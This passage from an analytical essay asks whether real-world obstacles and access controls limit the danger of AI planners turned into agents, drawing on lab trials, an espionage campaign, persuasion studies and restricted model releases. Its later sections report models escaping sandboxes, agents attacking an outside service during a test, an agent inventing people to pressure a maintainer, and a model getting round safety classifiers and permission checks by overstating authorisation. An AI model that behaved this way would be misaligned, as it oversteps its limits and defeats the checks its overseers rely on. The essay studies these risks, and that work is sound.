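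Even for accidents, a thousandfold reduction is probably too optimistic, because the people who change the setting aren't a random sample. If they are mostly experienced users with ambitious projects, their agents will do more and harder work than the average user's agent.

A default also belongs to a product, not the model inside it. Someone who writes their own ten-line loop has no default to change, because the loop has an approval step only if they write one. The same is true of companies that run agents for their own purposes. OpenAI's agents were taking an automated test when they attacked Hugging Face, and nobody was there to approve their commands.

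## How much do obstacles in the world reduce the danger of a good plan?

An agent that needs nobody's approval can still fail. A loop around a planner can at first only send and receive data, but most ambitious plans also need physical labor, materials, money, time and other people's cooperation. For this reason, some critics of Tallinn accept that people will convert planners into agents but doubt that the agents could do much. In terms of the earlier model, they expect *c*, the chance that a running plan succeeds, to be tiny for any catastrophic plan.

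Tallinn's own example shows why. The atmosphere contains about 1,200 trillion tonnes of oxygen, and people use up roughly 40 billion tonnes a year by burning coal, oil and gas. At that rate the oxygen would last about 30,000 years. To remove it all in ten years, a program that sends packets would have to start a process that consumes oxygen 3,000 times as fast.

Karnofsky made two versions of this reply in 2011. His remark that hooking a car up to Google Maps is "neither easy nor tempting" was partly about equipment, since a route on a screen can't turn a steering wheel. On 26 May, in Karnofsky and Tallinn, he applied the same idea to plans in general. He wrote that a master program that only sends packets might not accomplish as much as "a well-funded, able-bodied human". But he didn't put much weight on this. He knew the argument that a sufficiently intelligent machine would figure out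 how to overpower people, as people had figured out how to kill elephants, and he thought it was probably correct.

His comparison is about a program working alone. In cases of misuse, the program has help from a person who can act physically and may have a lot of money. Karnofsky's greedy owner, for example, would read the plan and carry it out himself. The obstacles that matter most for misuse are therefore those that remain even with a person's help.

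### From ability to effect

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and a later guide to it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a long causal chain separates increases in AI's abilities from their effects on society. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the chain with law firms. Creating a better language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading many firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Any of these stages can be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

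They also argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. For example, doubling a planner's intelligence doesn't make a ship cross the Atlantic faster.

This second argument bears directly on Tallinn's. The argument about diffusion is less relevant, because a person who wants to do harm needs only one plan to work once, and doesn't need thousands of firms to retrain their staff or a regulator to approve a product. Narayanan and Kapoor use the barriers to diffusion mainly to predict slow economic change. On safety, they mostly argue that people can keep AI under control even if its goals are imperfect. They say that a reader could accept either argument without the other.

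### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much a planner helps people who have hands and equipment but little skill. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

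The main test was whether participants completed a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial may have missed a real benefit, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of a novice's odds of finishing.

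The researchers therefore combined the results from all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that language models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely. People with the models also got further on average, and for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of them completed the step.

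Some of the failures came from mistakes in the plans. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and a novice had little chance of noticing the errors. Other failures seem to have happened because the manual work was difficult. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it.

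These two kinds of failure limit *c* in different ways. Suppose a novice can successfully carry out one correct plan in ten, and incorrect plans always fail. If half of the planner's plans are correct, the novice will succeed 5% of the time. A planner whose plans were always correct would raise this only to 10%, because the remaining failures come from the novice's execution. The planner could raise the rate further only by making plans that are easier to carry out or by teaching the novice during the work.

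The trial left out some obstacles. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and materials, so nobody had to find, buy or hide anything. The participants also never had to combine the tasks into a complete project. In these respects, the real work would be harder. But the models were from mid-2025, the participants had just four hours of training in how to use them, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. As of October 2026 there was no known trial of this kind with 2026 models, so the 5.2% is a poor guide to what a novice could do now.

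### A hacking campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of its models. Two months later it described the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed it with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to SecureWorld's summary of the findings, *Anthropic* (2025), the group used Claude Code to automate 80 to 90% of the work of its intrusions and targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government.

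People supplied the goal, and the model did most of the work. This is close to what Tallinn described, except that his master program would have run without anyone's help.

The campaign also met obstacles, and the attackers breached only a small number of the organisations, as Qasim (2025) reports in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*. Some of the trouble came from the model, Claude, which Anthropic said sometimes invented login details or claimed to have found secret information that was public. Attackers have to check such claims, which uses up some of the time the model saved.

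### Physical and digital plans

The two cases are consistent with planners being dangerous when a computer can carry out the plan and fairly harmless when the plan requires physical work. But the cases differ in several other ways too, so something else could explain the difference in danger.

| | Laboratory trial | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | Novices | A state-sponsored group |
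| Who carried out the steps | The novices | Mostly the model |
| Comparison group without AI | Yes | No |
| Result | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without the models | A small number of about 30 targets breached |

The campaign may have succeeded where it did because the attackers were experts. Experts can recognise a bad suggestion and ask for a better one, which the novices often couldn't do. We also don't know how many organisations the same group would have breached without Claude. It might have breached just as many, only more slowly. If the laboratory study had lacked a comparison group, its four successes with the help of language models might have looked like alarming evidence of what the models could do.

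A fairer test would give the same people the same model for a digital task and a physical task that experts find equally hard. Until someone runs that test, the reason to distinguish between them is more how digital and physical tasks differ than what happened in these two cases.

One difference is how much time a failed attempt wastes. An agent can retry a failed command within seconds, but a novice whose batch of cells dies may lose several days. Suppose every attempt has a 5% chance of success. With the same plan, someone with time for three attempts will succeed at least once about 14% of the time, and someone with time for 50 will do so about 92% of the time.

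This assumes that the attempts are independent and that failure has no consequences. On someone else's network, each failed attempt may alert the defenders. Anthropic spotted the espionage campaign and shut it down, so even a digital plan may not get as many attempts as its owner wants.

The other difference is that a shell can run a language model's output directly. A laboratory can't, unless someone installs machines that accept instructions, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where language models are connected to tools that automate laboratory work. As people connect more equipment to computers, as they have with cars, it will become possible to carry out more physical plans digitally.

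### Planning around the obstacles

Tallinn's defenders can reply that a competent planner takes obstacles into account when it makes a plan. The parcel planner can't ride a bicycle, but it can still choose delivery by bicycle because the £10 price includes a cyclist. A more general planner without hands, money or a laboratory would likewise look for plans that don't need them, or for ways to get them.

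This reply is right about what good planning involves, but it doesn't show how high *c* will be. Suppose a plan has a 5% chance of success if a novice does the work and a 60% chance if an expert does, but only one expert in five would agree to help. Seeking an expert's help then gives the plan a 12% chance of success. A good planner would do that and more than double its chances, but it would still fail 88% of the time. How much a planner gains by planning around an obstacle depends on the alternatives, and for some goals they may all be bad.

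Agents already try to get past people who stand in their way. In AISI's tests, one agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer. It treated the maintainer's consent as one more thing to obtain, but failed to get it.

### Talking people into helping

A planner that can reliably persuade people could get them to do physical tasks for it and give it money and access. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with nearly 19,000 text conversations, in which either a person or an AI system tried to persuade a participant who wasn't told which it was.

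Most of the conversations were about British political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking about it for a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, the gap was 4.1 points.

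The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to about the debaters' message length and writing speed, the systems did no better than the debaters who had practised.

A tie with some of the world's best debaters is not very reassuring about the danger of planners, because few people could hire 43 such debaters, but anyone who can run one copy of a model can usually run many. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied.

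Changing an opinion takes little effort, however, and a plan needs people to act. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6p compared with a conversation about something unrelated. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p.

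This result is some evidence against the prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Giving money away is against one's self-interest in a narrow sense, and the AI was more than three times as effective as trained people. But this was a much easier task than persuading a laboratory worker to risk prison, since the most anyone could lose was £1 and most people already approve of helping children.

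The effects also faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from the political experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision. Fading would be an obstacle to a plan that needs someone's loyalty for a year, but not to one that only needs them to open a door the same day.

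Hackenburg and colleagues list several barriers that a persuasive AI would face outside their experiment. Platforms may require users to prove who they are, so the AI can't always reach its intended audience. Participants were also paid, and without payment it is hard to get a stranger to spend 14 minutes in a text conversation.

A planner could try to make up for a low success rate by contacting many people, but some of them would report the plan. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to help with an openly criminal plan, one in 100 would report it, and a single report is enough to stop it. The chance of finding a helper before somebody reports the plan is then 1 in 101, or about 1%. If the AI were persuasive enough to triple the share of people who agree, the chance would rise only to about 3%. Sending more messages wouldn't help, because each one would still be far more likely to reach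 someone who reports the plan than someone who helps.

The figures are very different if the request seems innocent. If half the people asked would do an ordinary paid job and only one in 1,000 would find it suspicious, the planner will almost certainly find someone willing before anyone becomes suspicious. It would need little persuasion, because couriers, freelancers and laboratories already do paid work for strangers. A planner that can divide a harmful plan into harmless-looking jobs has a much better chance than one that needs a willing conspirator, provided it has the money.

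How often this would work depends on whether the harmful plan has a step that can't be made to look harmless, and whether anyone is watching for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the limits on AI systems are, and should be, external to them, which suggests deliberately strengthening the checks at such steps. For example, a supplier of dangerous materials might ship only to laboratories it has inspected. Even a planner that wrote a flawless order and paid in full would still need someone inside one of those laboratories to accept the delivery.

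## Can access control decide who gives a planner its goals?

The company that runs a planner can control access to it, much as a supplier controls access to materials by shipping only to inspected laboratories. If the danger depends on who supplies the goal and what the planner can reach, the company can address it by choosing its users carefully and removing the risky connections. A stranger with a master program would then have no planner to attach it to.

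### Karnofsky's remedy and the owner

Karnofsky gave an early version of this reply in 2012, when he considered people who might build an agent to get ahead of their rivals. He thought they would ignore Friendly AI research, so the right response was "security measures aiming to stop humans from launching unsafe agent-AIs". He didn't describe these measures or say who would enforce them.

Such measures might do nothing about his main worry of a year earlier, that a person would use the system to take control of the world, because that person could easily be the owner. In Karnofsky and Tallinn, he called his Google Maps AGI the most likely kind of "basement AI", meaning one that gives a decisive advantage to whoever activates theirs a day before anyone else. If he had owned such a system, he would have felt fairly confident of having at least a week's lead, which he thought would be plenty.

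Access control can't stop a planner's owner from giving it goals, because the owner decides who has access. Only an outsider could stop the owner, and the outsider would have to know that the planner existed. It is easier to know about the models of 2026 than about a program in a basement, because the models run in large data centres and companies advertise them.

A government can overrule a company about which customers may use its models, and the US government has already done so once. *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled some access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 in response to an export control directive. Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 trusted US companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’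 US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026). Controlling what a company's own staff ask a model to do would take a different kind of rule, such as one that lets outside inspectors see how the company uses its models.

### Users, tools and weights

A company can limit who queries its model, what tools and networks the model can reach, and who holds the weights (the parameters). The table shows how each limit applies to the harms described earlier, and it separates deliberate misuse by outsiders from deliberate misuse by the owner.

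| Source of harm | Limits on users | Limits on tools | Secure weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's harmful goal | Keep most outsiders away | Stop the model acting on the plan, but not a person who reads it | Stop outsiders running a copy without limits |
| The owner's harmful goal | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| An innocent request that goes wrong | No effect | Contain some of the damage | No effect |
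| A goal of the planner's own | No effect | Contain some of the damage | Stop the planner copying itself elsewhere |

Limiting who can use a planner lowers *q*, the share of requests with a harmful goal. These limits depend on the provider's judgment of each customer, so they fail when a trusted customer has bad intentions or loses a password. They also don't stop well-meaning customers from asking for something harmful by mistake.

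Limiting a planner's tools doesn't require judging its users. If the parcel planner has no connection to `book`, nobody can make it order a courier, whatever goal they type. Tallinn wanted limits of this kind in 2011, when he told Karnofsky that a powerful optimiser would be safe only if its interactions with its environment were limited, and that this could be hard to arrange. He also mentioned "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it departed from its expected behaviour. But limiting the planner's tools doesn't stop a person from reading its plan and carrying it out.

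Both kinds of limit depend on keeping the weights secure. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, choose its tools and decide who else can use it. They can also make more copies, so the company can't take the model back. Companies that release open-weight models deliberately give everyone this power.

### One model under two names

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes them as the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards lifted in Mythos for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The next versions, released on 1 September, had identical weights too, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The difference is in the programs around the model. In simplified Python, they work like this:

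```
def answer(user, request):
    if risky(request) and user not in verified:
        return weaker_model(request)
    return model(request)
```

Someone who asks Fable to plan a delivery gets the strongest model. If they ask for an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, `risky` should catch the request and pass it to a weaker model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the version released in November used Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for biology requests. Verified organisations bypass the check. The real system treats cybersecurity and biology separately, and Mythos keeps some safeguards of its own.

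This check is about as short as Tallinn's master program and also sits outside the planner. Someone who stole the weights could call `model(request)` without the check. They might still meet refusals that the model learned in training, though further training can often remove these.

The difficult part is writing `risky`. When Fable 5 came out, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, yet Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Both could be true if, for example, only ten of every 100 requests that the older version blocked were harmful. The newer version could then let 55 harmless requests through and still block all ten harmful ones, but we can't tell from the number of blocked requests whether it did.

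Anthropic also offers a product that restricts the task instead of the customer. All its large business customers can use Claude Security, which runs Mythos to scan code for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review. Customers outside the verification program can therefore use the stronger planner, but only for one kind of goal. The product limits the goals even though the model itself may accept almost any goal, as step 1 of Tallinn's argument requires. The restriction is imperfect because finding a flaw is also the first stage of exploiting it. Fable 5.1 already lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities.

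The group with direct access to Mythos has grown. In early September it included only certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). By 9 November, when version 5.2 came out, Anthropic had expanded the verification programs through which organisations could apply for access to do cybersecurity or biomedical work, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden...* (2026) announced access for verified security teams in the US public sector.

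As the group of approved users grows, more depends on what the model will do for them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and that it was more likely to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. For example, an employee of an approved firm might tell the model that another company had agreed to a test attack, and the model couldn't check whether that was true.

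OpenAI has taken a similar approach. In September 2026 it restricted the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, to a small group of testers. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a version of Astra trained for security research. The company rates this model "Critical" for cybersecurity, one step above the "High" it gave the previous one.

OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its program for authorised work such as developing exploits. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all approved Daybreak Red customers the same day and planned to give them GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks. Under this kind of restriction, people outside the first group still get each model, but later, often when the first group has moved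 on to a better one.

### A borrowed login

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few partners, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco, access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Members of a private Discord channel gained access to it on the day of the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor or was a contractor himself. They guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from Mercor, an AI training startup (Fortune, 2026).

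Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. The statement does not confirm the details of the intrusion. There was no sign that the group had reached Anthropic's own systems.

If the reports are right, the limit on who could use the model failed almost immediately, but the consequences were mild. The group used the model to build simple websites, not for attacks. They could query the model but apparently didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could still lock them out once it knew which login they were using. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, so people with worse intentions could have done a lot of harm before they were locked out.

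Each new partner adds more logins to protect. Suppose each partner has a 2% chance of losing control of one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one loss that year is about 18% with ten partners and about 87% with 100. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI added protections against stolen credentials to GPT-6 Cyber. If such protections cut each partner's risk from 2% to 0.2%, the chance with 100 partners would fall to about 18%.

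### How long does a restriction last?

Restricting access to one company's model achieves much less once people can download an equally capable one. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, AISI estimated that two of them were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. These figures suggest that a restriction mostly delays wider access to a model's abilities, and that its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

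OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, has released fixes for many of them. The researchers also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers, with proposed patches. The search for Linux flaws cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relayed a report by TechCrunch. That is less than $1,300 for each vulnerability, which many software companies could afford.

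A patch protects a computer only after someone installs it. Suppose a patch is ready on the first day, and half of the remaining unpatched computers receive it in each fixed period. The share still exposed when attackers catch up depends heavily on how long that period is.

| Time for half to install the patch | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 0.8% |
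| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |

A browser that updates itself might do better than the top row, while industrial equipment could do far worse than the bottom row because its owners may be unable to stop it for an update. Even these figures are optimistic, because defenders first have to find the flaw and write the patch.

A head start helps less in biology because a software update can't fix a weakness in the human body, and developing a new vaccine and giving it to enough people would probably take longer than seven months. Suppliers could still use the time to tighten their checks on orders, which would lower *c*, the chance that a harmful plan succeeds once someone tries it.

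Defenders also need access to the restricted model, or only its owner benefits from the head start. Amodei said that Anthropic had planned to open Mythos more widely in February 2026 but took four more months to build protections against misuse, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). Defenders who wait four months for a restricted model may get it at about the time attackers can download a comparable one.

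The June export order caused a similar problem. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco kept access to the preview version, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Some researchers say the limits in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's program for defenders, also put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

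This complaint is strongest where the open-weight model is good enough for the attack. If an attack requires an ability that only the restricted models have, keeping those models from attackers still helps, even if it inconveniences some defenders. AISI's estimate of four to seven months implies that such abilities exist at any given time, though the specific abilities keep changing.

The lag may shrink through distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. This can transfer some of a restricted model's abilities without anyone stealing the weights. Amodei said distillation was not a serious commercial threat to Anthropic, but he was more worried that the copy would inherit dangerous abilities without the restrictions. OpenAI says it has seen more attempts at distillation. The technique requires only query access, so a company that lets in more users also gives more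 people a chance to copy its model's abilities. Theft of a model's weights would be worse, because the thief would have no lag at all.

The lag could also grow if the companies behind the best open-weight models stop publishing the weights or can't get enough computing power to keep up. If the leading companies wait longer to release their strongest models, open-weight models may look closer to the frontier than they are, because outsiders can compare them only with released models.

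The lag in months is also a poor measure of how much weaker the open-weight models are. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every four months, a model four months behind can handle tasks half as long, but if it doubles every two months, that model can handle tasks only a quarter as long. Faster progress would make a restriction more valuable while it lasted. But defenders would still have only the same few months to prepare for attackers with a much better planner.

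### Was the barrier there?

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models under test had reached real organisations because of configuration errors. The people running such tests are allowed to use the models, so this can happen without anyone stealing weights. The relevant control is the limit on the models' tools and network access, which should have kept them inside a simulation.

People had misconfigured the test and left a route to the outside, so these cases don't show that a model can break through a properly built barrier. Access control didn't fail in the narrow sense, because the part that would have blocked that route wasn't in place.

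But access control depends on people setting it up correctly every time. Suppose a company misconfigures 5% of its test environments, and a model escapes from 1% of the others. The barrier is then missing or broken in 5.95% of tests. Making the properly configured barriers ten times as strong would reduce that share only to about 5.1%, while halving the number of configuration errors would reduce it to about 3.5%. On these invented figures, having a second person check the settings would help more than a much stronger barrier if that person caught half the errors.

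Models can also get through existing barriers, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face. In controlled security tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several vulnerabilities to escape isolated virtual environments and run code on the host computers. OpenAI used the results to patch software and tighten its network restrictions. An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its isolated environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity.

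So a barrier that would hold a weak planner may not hold a strong one. This is a problem for the reply about access control, because people need the barrier more when the planner is better. The company has one advantage, since it can have the planner search for holes in the barrier before anyone else uses the planner.

When a barrier has a hole, its effectiveness depends largely on whether the model tries to get through. Anthropic tested this with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox.

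| Model | Scenarios in which it used files or credentials outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

A loss of ability can't easily explain the large fall from 39% to 3.1% within the Mythos line, since Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. However, Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

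OpenAI ran a similar test by placing a tempting service outside the limits of a task. GPT-6 Cyber left it alone in 99.93% of runs without special safety instructions and in every run with them. At the lower rate, the model would still attack the service in about 700 of a million runs. The company trained the model on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, so these results may not carry over to situations that look very different.

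In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic found a more ordinary example when it monitored its own staff's work with Mythos 5.1. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks that were broken, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started more copies of itself with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic saw this in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. Approved users had set these tasks, so choosing users more carefully would not have helped.
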